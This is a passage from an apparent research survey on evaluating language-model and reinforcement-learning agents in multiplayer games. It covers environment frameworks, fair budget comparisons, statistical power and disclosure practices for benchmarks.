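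OpenEnv, from Meta and Hugging Face, packages environments in containers that other software can reach over a network. It is mainly meant for training language models that use tools. Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026) announced that a committee of nine organizations, including Meta's PyTorch team and Nvidia, would coordinate the project. It also listed Scale AI and a Stanford laboratory among the project's supporters. The committee has since grown to eleven organizations, according to Hugging Face's *OpenEnv*, which still calls the project experimental.

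OpenEnv deliberately leaves rewards and scoring to other libraries. Its version of OpenSpiel has only six games, and just two of them, tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, have an opponent. That opponent either moves at random or always picks the first or last legal action. Only one outside agent can take part, so two agents can't play each other, even though OpenSpiel itself allows it.

AgentBeats lets outside agents connect without becoming part of the environment's code. A "judge" agent contains the test, sends tasks to the agents it is testing, collects their answers and calculates the scores. The messages follow two public protocols: A2A, which Google introduced for passing tasks between agents, and MCP, which gives agents access to tools. *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents* (2026) explains that a developer has to support A2A only once to enter an agent in many tests. Ten agents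 and twenty benchmarks could then need 30 connections, one for each agent and benchmark, instead of 200.

A2A probably saves less work for trained policies. It standardizes how agents send messages, but not how a judge describes a poker hand. A language model can usually work from a new description, but a trained policy would need a new translator for each judge.

*AgentBeats* (Liu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-month competition with 298 judge agents in 12 categories and 467 agents for them to test, which is good evidence that people will build for the system. The researchers also checked that the system reproduced published results, but they did this with coding agents, so the check doesn't show how well it would reproduce results from games.

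Researchers also use the AgentBeats approach outside the competition. In *An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc* (2026), the judge treats each agent as a black box that can run on another machine or behind a firewall. This lets companies enter agents without revealing how they work. But the judge can't easily check which model an agent uses or what tools it has, so the results apply only to each agent as a whole.

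| Layer | What it standardizes | What it leaves open | Players it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gymnasium and PettingZoo | Starting a game and submitting actions | The format of observations and actions | Trained policies |
| OpenSpiel | Rules, algorithms and some measures | Prompts and parsers | Trained policies and search programs |
| TextArena | Text games, matchmaking and ratings | The harness | Language models and humans |
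| OpenEnv | Packaging and remote access | Rewards and scoring | Language models in training |
| AgentBeats | Messages between judges and agents | Game rules and descriptions | Complete language-model agents |

### How MOSAIC puts different players in one game

*MOSAIC* (Mousa, Liu and colleagues, 2026) standardizes the player's side instead. Each player runs in a separate process, called a worker, with its own software, so players built with different training libraries can take part without changes to those libraries. The platform sends each worker short messages, such as an instruction to reset with a given random seed or to take a step. The worker replies with an action and the reward, or reports that the game has ended or that something has failed.

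An "operator" assigns workers to places in the game. It can be a trained policy, a language model, a vision-language model, a human at a keyboard or a simple baseline, such as a random player. The rest of the platform handles them all in the same way. One mode runs several operators side by side from the same seed, one step at a time, so researchers can see where their behaviour differs. Another mode runs long experiments from a script. The documentation covers 33 families of environments.

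Mousa and colleagues describe a two-against-two soccer game in which the green team pairs a trained policy with GPT-4o and the blue team pairs a copy of the same policy with a random player. They say this isolates the effect of using a different kind of agent. A green win would show that GPT-4o is a better teammate than a random player, which is a low standard. To compare GPT-4o with a trained policy, they would have to replace the random player with another trained policy. Even then, copies of one policy might have an advantage because they had learned to play together.

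Mousa and colleagues call their framework "deterministic", but its shared seeds control less than that word suggests. The seeds fix the starting position, but not what happens once the players act differently, and language models don't always repeat their own decisions. The common interface also doesn't guarantee that players get equivalent information, since each worker prepares the game for its own player.

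### Is MOSAIC the first system of its kind?

Mousa and colleagues write that existing infrastructure can't put different kinds of agents in the same environment, and that this makes a fair comparison impossible. To support this, they survey eleven reinforcement learning frameworks and twelve benchmarks for language models. They check which kinds of player each system supports, whether outside algorithms can join without changes to their code, whether the system has a live display, and whether it can compare different kinds of player from shared seeds. Only MOSAIC meets every criterion.

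The survey does show a real divide, since none of the eleven reinforcement learning frameworks supports language models and only one, Overcooked-AI, supports human players. But its claim that the benchmarks cover only language agents is too strong, because its own table lists TextArena as supporting human players and LLM Chess as supporting reinforcement learning.

The broad claim is wrong, because earlier studies had already put different kinds of agent in the same game. GTBench had language models play against tree search in 2024. BotzoneBench, which the survey lists as supporting only language models, had them play against programs that included trained policies, with the same random seeds for every model. DECE also has language models play against search programs, but it came after MOSAIC. The survey leaves out GTBench and OpenSpiel.

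It also leaves out the closest predecessor, Game Reasoning Arena, which Cipolina-Kun and colleagues published in August 2025. In that software, language models, humans and random players all choose actions through the same function, and it handles seeds and simultaneous moves. Game Reasoning Arena also advertises comparisons with reinforcement learning agents, but the included agents it lists are random, human and language-model players. Users can add others.

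MOSAIC seems to be the first system to let researchers combine policies from several training libraries with language models, vision-language models and humans, and assign them to any places in a game, including on the same team. Earlier systems mostly connected specific kinds of player to specific games, often only as opponents. MOSAIC's flexibility is a useful advance for studying mixed teams, but a much narrower one than the claim that such comparisons were impossible before.

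MOSAIC also doesn't cover every kind of agent. Search programs aren't among its operator types, and none of the commands that Mousa and colleagues describe lets a player copy the game state. A developer could presumably add a worker with its own simulator, but would have to keep that simulator synchronized with the real game and prevent it from revealing hidden information.

Mousa and colleagues report no results from matches between different kinds of agent. They measured only the live display, which handles about 354,000 small images per second, or 21,700 larger ones, when 60 would be enough for smooth viewing. We don't yet know whether GPT-4o or a trained policy plays better soccer, or whether the platform allows a fair comparison between them.

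### Why hasn't one standard won?

One reason no standard environment hosts every kind of agent is that developers want different things. Researchers who train policies need to run huge numbers of steps quickly, so they prefer arrays and fast code on one machine. Researchers who test language models care more about prompts, tools and connections to outside companies. Lacoste and colleagues similarly note that the agent platform OpenEnv grew out of Hugging Face's community and AgentBeats out of competitions, and that each serves its original users well.

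Multiplayer games are also not the main focus of most of these projects. In *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of environments for language-model agents, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) conclude that existing environments are poorly suited to multi-agent settings.

Every shared environment also needs people to maintain it for years after the original paper. The Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* (2026) describe an April update to PettingZoo that added support for two newer versions of the programming language Python. The same update removed a game called Waterworld and a group of environments that now have their own package. Someone who wants to repeat an old Waterworld experiment therefore needs an older version of PettingZoo, which may not run on a current system.

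Many published benchmarks combine the rules, prompt, parser and error handling in one program. This is quicker to write, but anyone who wants to add a trained policy has to separate these parts first. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) identified a version of this problem in agent benchmarks generally, where evaluation scripts were written for a design that not all agents had.

Researchers also have little to gain personally from reuse. They can publish a new benchmark as a paper, while moving an old one to a shared interface mostly saves other people time. Lacoste and colleagues counted more than 300 benchmarks for agents and expected the number to double by the end of 2026. They also described a deadlock: platform developers wait for more benchmarks to adopt a standard, while benchmark authors wait for more platforms to adopt it. To break the deadlock, they proposed doing much of the early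 work themselves, but they had converted only nine benchmarks when they published CUBE.

More cooperation may be possible than the number of proposals suggests. *CUBE* and *AgentBeats* share seven authors, and Lacoste and colleagues point out that an AgentBeats judge could run a benchmark packaged with CUBE.

### The case against a single standard

The main danger of a single standard is that designers would overfit their agents to it. Lacoste and colleagues make this argument against choosing a small official set of benchmarks, and they add that official sets tend to lose touch with real-world performance as a field advances. The Concordia contest gives some support to the concern about overfitting, since teams seem to have tuned their agents to the public scenarios.

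This objection applies more strongly to standard games than to a standard way of connecting players. With a common connection, researchers could replace the games more easily, which should make it harder to tune an agent to any one of them.

Developers could still tune a model to the interface that connects it to the games. Hugging Face notes that companies train models such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 to use their own harnesses, and gives this as one reason why those harnesses keep improving. If one game interface became dominant, companies could also train models on its message format, lists of legal moves and error messages. A model without this training might then score lower without being any worse at the games.

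A standard can also preserve design choices that suited an earlier kind of agent. In the original Gym, released in 2016, each action must finish before anything else happens. This works well for simulated games that respond immediately, but Lacoste and colleagues had to extend the design for agents that use slow tools. A standard built around today's language models might be just as awkward for later kinds of agent.

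Finally, a mistake in a shared rules engine would affect every study that used it. When two teams write the same game separately and get different results, the disagreement can expose a bug. If both use the same faulty engine, their results may agree and look more reliable than they are. OpenSpiel's users already run this risk to some extent, though more people look for mistakes in a widely used engine than in a program written for a single paper.

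## What would a fair comparison require?

A comparison can be unfair even when the agents share an environment, for example if one spends ten times as much on every move. Researchers have to decide what to keep equal based on what they want to claim.

### Three meanings of fairness

A comparison can be fair because every player has the same harness or the same budget, or because each plays at its best.

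To support a claim about models, a study should run them all in the same harness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues warn that publishing the details of a harness may not stop someone from deliberately choosing one that favours a particular model. Whoever runs the comparison should therefore choose the harness before seeing any scores, and ideally have no stake in any of the models.

A claim about frameworks calls for the same model and the same budget, so that extra model calls can't explain a gain.

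A study that makes claims about complete agents should let each one play at its best, in the harness its developers recommend. Someone choosing an agent has no reason to take away its tools. They do care about the price, so researchers should publish how much each agent cost to run next to its score.

These definitions can produce different winners from the same matches. In the board-game study by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3.8-Max outscores DeepSeek V4 Pro by 70.2% to 60.4% if each plays in its better harness, and by 58.3% to 54.2% if both play in OpenCode. But Qwen's better harness cost an average of $48 per match. Under a limit of $15 per match, Qwen would have to use OpenCode, which cost $14.98, while DeepSeek could keep its better harness, which cost $6.42. DeepSeek would then lead by 60.4% to 58.3%. That gap is well within the noise, but the limit would still erase Qwen's lead of almost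 ten points.

### What a larger budget buys

Many models have a setting for how much they think before answering. Shadarevian and colleagues tested four models at a low and a high setting in their generated betting games, with the same cards and opponents at both settings. This gave 260 pairs of results in which only the thinking setting differed. All four models won more chips at the high setting. The gain ranged from 0.06 chips per game for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.53 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain was statistically significant.

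In the main tournament, Gemini 3.1 Pro finished 0.47 chips per game ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Changing the thinking budget can therefore matter about as much as a new model generation, though the budget experiment was much smaller than the tournament. If the pairs were evenly divided, each model had only about 65 pairs, too few for the three smaller gains to establish a benefit or rule out a large one.

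Using more tokens doesn't always raise an agent's score. DeepSeek V4 Pro used 61 million tokens per match in OpenCode and 33 million in the DSH harness, but it scored no higher in OpenCode.

### Equal tokens, equal money or equal time

Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time when both use the same number of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Suppose also that doubling one model's tokens raises its win rate by ten percentage points. A's tokens cost four times as much as B's, but A writes twice as fast.

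| What the players have equal amounts of | A's tokens compared with B's | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The same | 60% |
| Money | A quarter | 40% |
| Time | Twice as many | 70% |

Token prices differ enough between models that the one using fewer tokens can cost more. In the chess matches of Plomecka and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra used about 6,700 tokens per turn, at a cost of 31 cents, while Grok 4.7 used about 30,000, at a cost of 17 cents.

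The board-game study shows how the choice of budget affects the winner. These are the agents with the highest average scores among those that stayed within each limit, using averages per player and match over the ten games:

| Limit | Best agent within it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | GPT-5.6-Luna in Codex | 29.6% |
| $5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash in DSH | 42.9% |
| $10 | DeepSeek V4 Pro in DSH | 60.4% |
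| $15 | GPT-5.6-Sol in OpenCode | 75.6% |
| 25 million tokens | Kimi-K2.7-Code in OpenCode | 25.2% |
| 28 million tokens | GPT-5.6-Sol in OpenCode | 75.6% |

Zhang and colleagues did a similar analysis for each game, with one frontier for money and one for tokens. An agent was on a frontier if no other agent played at least as well while using the same amount or less. GPT-5.6-Luna was on the money frontier in all ten games but on the token frontier in only three. Kimi-K2.7-Code was never on the money frontier but was on the token frontier in six games. Kimi used fewer tokens per match than Luna but cost five times as much.

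An agent's place on the frontier can depend on which matches are sampled. When the researchers resampled the matches, GPT-5.6-Sol in Codex stayed on the money frontier for Ark Nova 94% of the time, while Qwen3.8-Max in Qwen Code stayed on the money frontier for Wingspan only 47% of the time.

Even for a single model, a comparison by token count can differ from a comparison by cost. Qwen3.8-Max used 31% more tokens in Qwen Code than in OpenCode, but cost 3.2 times as much. On the study's price list, a million tokens cost $5.31 for output, $1.77 for new input, and $0.22 for input that the provider has recently processed and stored, so Qwen Code must have used a more expensive mix of tokens. Token counts also aren't fully comparable between models, because each model divides text into tokens differently.

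Plomecka and colleagues use an index to compare costs across games. For each game, they divide a model's cost per turn by the average for all models, and then take the geometric mean of these ratios. A model that costs half the average in one game and twice the average in another has an index of √(0.5 × 2) = 1. This stops expensive games such as poker from dominating the index, but the index doesn't measure what users will pay. If the average cost is 2 cents in the first game and 20 cents in the second, that model costs 41 cents for one turn of each, compared with an average of 22 cents.

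Six of their 39 models are on the resulting frontier. The cheapest is GPT-6 Luna, rated 78 at an adjusted cost of 0.13 cents per turn, and the most expensive is Gemini 4 Carbon, rated 424 at 27.74 cents. Claude Fable 5.2 is not on the frontier because Gemini 4 Argon costs about half as much and is rated slightly higher, though the difference in rating is too small to show that Argon plays better.

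How much an agent can do within a time limit depends on the hardware and on how busy the provider's servers are. A time limit also favours frameworks that make their calls in parallel, because five simultaneous calls cost five times as much as one but may take hardly any longer.

For two frameworks that use the same model, the best budget seems to be an amount of money at fixed prices, because it accounts for the different costs of input and output. Comparing different models under a money limit is useful in practice, but the result can change when a company changes its prices. Zhang and colleagues used prices from August 28, 2026, including a promotional rate for one of the models. Time matters most in live games, especially against humans.

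### A precedent from reinforcement learning

Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, who train teams of agents by trial and error, have already proposed a common protocol for problems like these. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) reviews 75 papers published from 2016 to 2022. The most popular algorithm in them was QMIX, and one of the most popular tests was SMAC, a set of 23 small battles in the game StarCraft.

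Papers reported very different results for QMIX in the same battle. Some had used different versions of the software or trained for longer. But in the battle that Gorsane and colleagues examined most closely, results still differed among papers that matched on these points and every other detail they reported. A third of the 75 papers gave no measure of uncertainty, and many didn't state how many test runs they had used.

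Gorsane and colleagues also showed how easily the choice of tests can change a conclusion. They reanalysed the original SMAC experiments, which compared four algorithms in 14 battles. Across all 14, QMIX performed better than an older algorithm called VDN. They then selected two easy, two medium and two hard battles, a typical mix in published papers. In these six, QMIX and VDN performed equally well, and VDN needed less training. An author could therefore have supported either result with a reasonable-looking set of battles.

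They recommended that researchers use fixed sets of tests and common statistical methods, and publish their code and all experimental details. They argued that if researchers widely adopted a standard protocol, they could compare results from different papers.

It isn't clear whether later papers followed the protocol. In *How much can change in a year?*, Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues (2023) added 29 papers from April to December 2022 to the same database. Results for QMIX still varied widely, except in easy battles. The share of papers that stated their number of test runs fell from 75% in 2021 to 63% in 2022, and papers reported the spread of their results about as often as before. Fewer papers used the easy battles, which was an improvement.

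This is a weak test of the protocol, which appeared in September 2022, probably after the experiments for many of those papers had ended. With 29 papers, the 63% also has a standard error of about nine points, so the fall may be due to chance. There doesn't seem to be a later count.

The episode also shows a danger of fixed tests. By 2021, the best algorithms won most of the popular battles nearly every time. Singh and colleagues note that SMAC's creators later found that an agent could solve it by memorizing what to do at each moment, because the battles contained so little randomness. A good protocol for language models should therefore fix how researchers choose the games, but include some games that nobody has practised.

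### One study in full

Suppose a team has built a framework that asks a model to predict the opponent's replies before it chooses a move. They want to know whether this works better than simply letting the model think for longer. They test both frameworks with three models, which makes six agents and 15 pairs of agents. Each pair plays four games, with 50 random seeds per game and one match from each seat:

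15 × 4 × 50 × 2 = 6,000 matches

Each pair plays 100 matches per game. For evenly matched agents, the standard error of a win rate in one game is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points.

All four games are two-player and zero-sum, since win rates are a poor measure of cooperation. Two of them, the board game Breakthrough and Leduc poker (a six-card relative of Kuhn poker), are public. The other two are held out, so the framework's developers can't see them in advance. One is a version of Breakthrough with new rules, written by someone outside the team. The other is a new betting game from a generator like the one Shadarevian and colleagues built. The team publishes the generator's settings beforehand and uses the first game that passes its checks, so nobody can pick a convenient one. If the framework helps in the public games but not in their new counterparts, its developers have probably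 tuned it too closely to the public ones.

The agents switch seats after each match, and the second match uses the same cards. Breakthrough has no cards, so the seed sets the first few moves at random to stop agents from repeating the same game. Each card-game match has 20 deals. The prompt states that the player with more chips at the end wins, because agents should know how they will be scored.

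Both frameworks receive the same rules, match record and list of legal moves, and the same parser reads their answers. The three models are dated versions with similar prices, so the same spending limit allows them similar amounts of thinking. Each agent can spend up to $2 per match at fixed prices and can see how much it has left.

The simpler framework can spend its whole budget on longer reasoning. In poker, majority voting would be a worse use of the money because it would spoil a good strategy. If a model correctly bluffs one time in three, a majority of five independent answers will be bluffs only 21% of the time.

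After an illegal or unreadable move, the agent gets one retry, charged to its allowance. If the retry also fails, or the allowance has run out, the software plays a random legal move and records the reason. Shadarevian and colleagues also used random moves when their parser failed, for at most 0.33% of moves. At that rate, an agent that makes 30 moves per match would have a random move in about 9% of its matches. The team should therefore publish the results both with and without the affected matches.

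Finally, the agents play two anchors in each game, which are tree-search programs that simulate 100 and 1,000 continuations per move. Later studies can use the same anchors to connect their results to these. With 25 seeds and both seats, this adds 6 × 2 × 4 × 25 × 2 = 2,400 matches, and only one side of each match costs money. The anchors should be limited by the number of simulations rather than by time. The tree-search program in the board-game study had both a maximum of 1,024 simulations and a target of 30 seconds, so it might play worse on a slower computer.

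### Separating the model from the framework

The team can fit a Bradley–Terry model to the results of each game, with the agent's strength divided into three parts:

strength = model effect + framework effect + interaction

Suppose the averages over the four games, in Elo points, look like this:

| Model | Longer thinking | Predicting replies | Gain from predicting replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40 | 80 | +40 |
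| Model 2 | 10 | 30 | +20 |
| Model 3 | −50 | −110 | −60 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The new framework helps Models 1 and 2 but hurts Model 3, and these effects average to zero. A study that tested only one of the models would have reported a success or a failure depending on which model it used.

To estimate the uncertainty, the team resamples the seeds, keeping all the matches from each seed together. If the agents are fairly evenly matched, the 6,000 matches should give roughly this precision for averages over the four games:

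| Quantity | Standard error | Difference the study has an 80% chance of detecting |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of the framework | 6 Elo points | 16 Elo points |
| Its effect on one model | 10 | 28 |
| Difference between its effects on two models | 14 | 40 |

For a single game, all these figures double. An effect of 16 Elo points corresponds to winning about 52% of matches, so the study can detect small average effects. It is much less sensitive to interactions, which is one reason small factorial studies often leave them uncertain.

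Zhang, Xu and colleagues also recommend publishing the number of ranking reversals and a statistic called partial eta-squared, which measures the interaction as a share of the interaction plus random error. They point out that it tends to be too high in small studies and that a large value doesn't always mean the ranking changes. Reporting the effects themselves, with their intervals, seems more useful.

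This precision applies only to the four games in the study. In the board-game study, the difference between Qwen Code and OpenCode for Qwen3.8-Max had a standard deviation of 23 points across ten games. Some of that was noise, but if the real difference varied that much between games, a four-game average would have a standard error of about 11 points as an estimate for similar games. More matches in the same four games wouldn't reduce that error. To support a general claim, the team would do better to play 20 games with 10 seeds each, which also takes 6,000 matches.

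### Would it cost too much?

The allowance limits spending to $24,000 for the 6,000 matches and $4,800 for the anchor matches. The team would probably spend less. Poker sessions of 100 hands each accounted for 72.5% of what Plomecka and colleagues spent. Their other matches averaged about $3.40, and 6,000 matches at that price would cost about $20,000.

Most groups should choose short games, because longer ones would cost more. The average agent in the board-game study cost nearly $13 per match, so 6,000 two-player matches would cost about $150,000. One agent, Qwen3.8-Max in Qwen Code, cost $113 per match in Ark Nova and $5 in 7 Wonders.

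For a group that can't afford $20,000, a reasonable minimum is two models, two frameworks and two games, one public and one held out. The four agents form six pairs, and each pair plays 50 seeds per game from both seats. That makes 6 × 2 × 50 × 2 = 1,200 matches, which would cost about $4,000. Playing each agent against one anchor per game, with 25 seeds and both seats, adds 400 cheaper matches. This design has an 80% chance of detecting an average framework effect of 34 Elo points, or a win rate of about 55%. It would usually miss an interaction smaller than about 70 points, so finding no interaction wouldn't show that the framework helps both models equally.

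Plomecka and colleagues' scheduler wouldn't save much here, because these agents are likely to be close in strength.

### Can tuning ever be equal?

A harder objection is that developers usually spend more effort on their own framework than on the one they compare it with. Singh and colleagues give an example from reinforcement learning, where QMIX is still competitive with newer algorithms if researchers choose its settings well. Some of the newer algorithms' apparent advantage may therefore have come from comparisons with poorly tuned versions of QMIX.

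Researchers can't make tuning completely equal, because a framework may benefit from years of earlier work and its developers will understand it better than anyone else. They can still give both sides the same number of practice matches and the same amount of money, and invite the older framework's developers to choose its settings. They can also record each framework's score during tuning. If one is still improving quickly when its matches or money run out, the comparison is premature.

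Held-out games limit how much game-specific tuning can help, but they can't remove the advantage of better general engineering. The conclusion should therefore be about the two agent versions tested, after a stated amount of tuning. The result would be weaker evidence about whether predicting an opponent's replies is a good idea in general.

### What to disclose

Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose that every benchmark result should come with a "harness card". It would describe the agent's running environment and limits, tools, memory, retry rules, logs, checks and permissions. Game studies also need to disclose their opponents, seats and scoring. A short list could cover the most serious errors:

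- The exact model version, provider and thinking setting. Otherwise, readers may credit a framework with an improvement that came from a model update or longer thinking.
- The harness code and all prompts. These prevent readers from crediting the model with work that the software did.
- Tokens, money and time per match, with the date of the prices. Without them, extra computation can look like a better method.
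- Results for every pair of agents, from each seat. An average alone can hide an easy set of opponents or an advantage from going first.
- The number of illegal moves, retries, substitute moves and exhausted budgets for each agent. This prevents readers from mistaking formatting problems for bad strategy.
- The planned games and scoring rule, with the date the team fixed them and the results of any games it later dropped. These make it harder to choose tests that favour one side.
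- The practice matches and money each framework received. Readers can then see whether one side had more tuning.
- A record of every match, including its seed. Other researchers can use it to score the same play differently and to check that the intervals don't treat related matches as independent.
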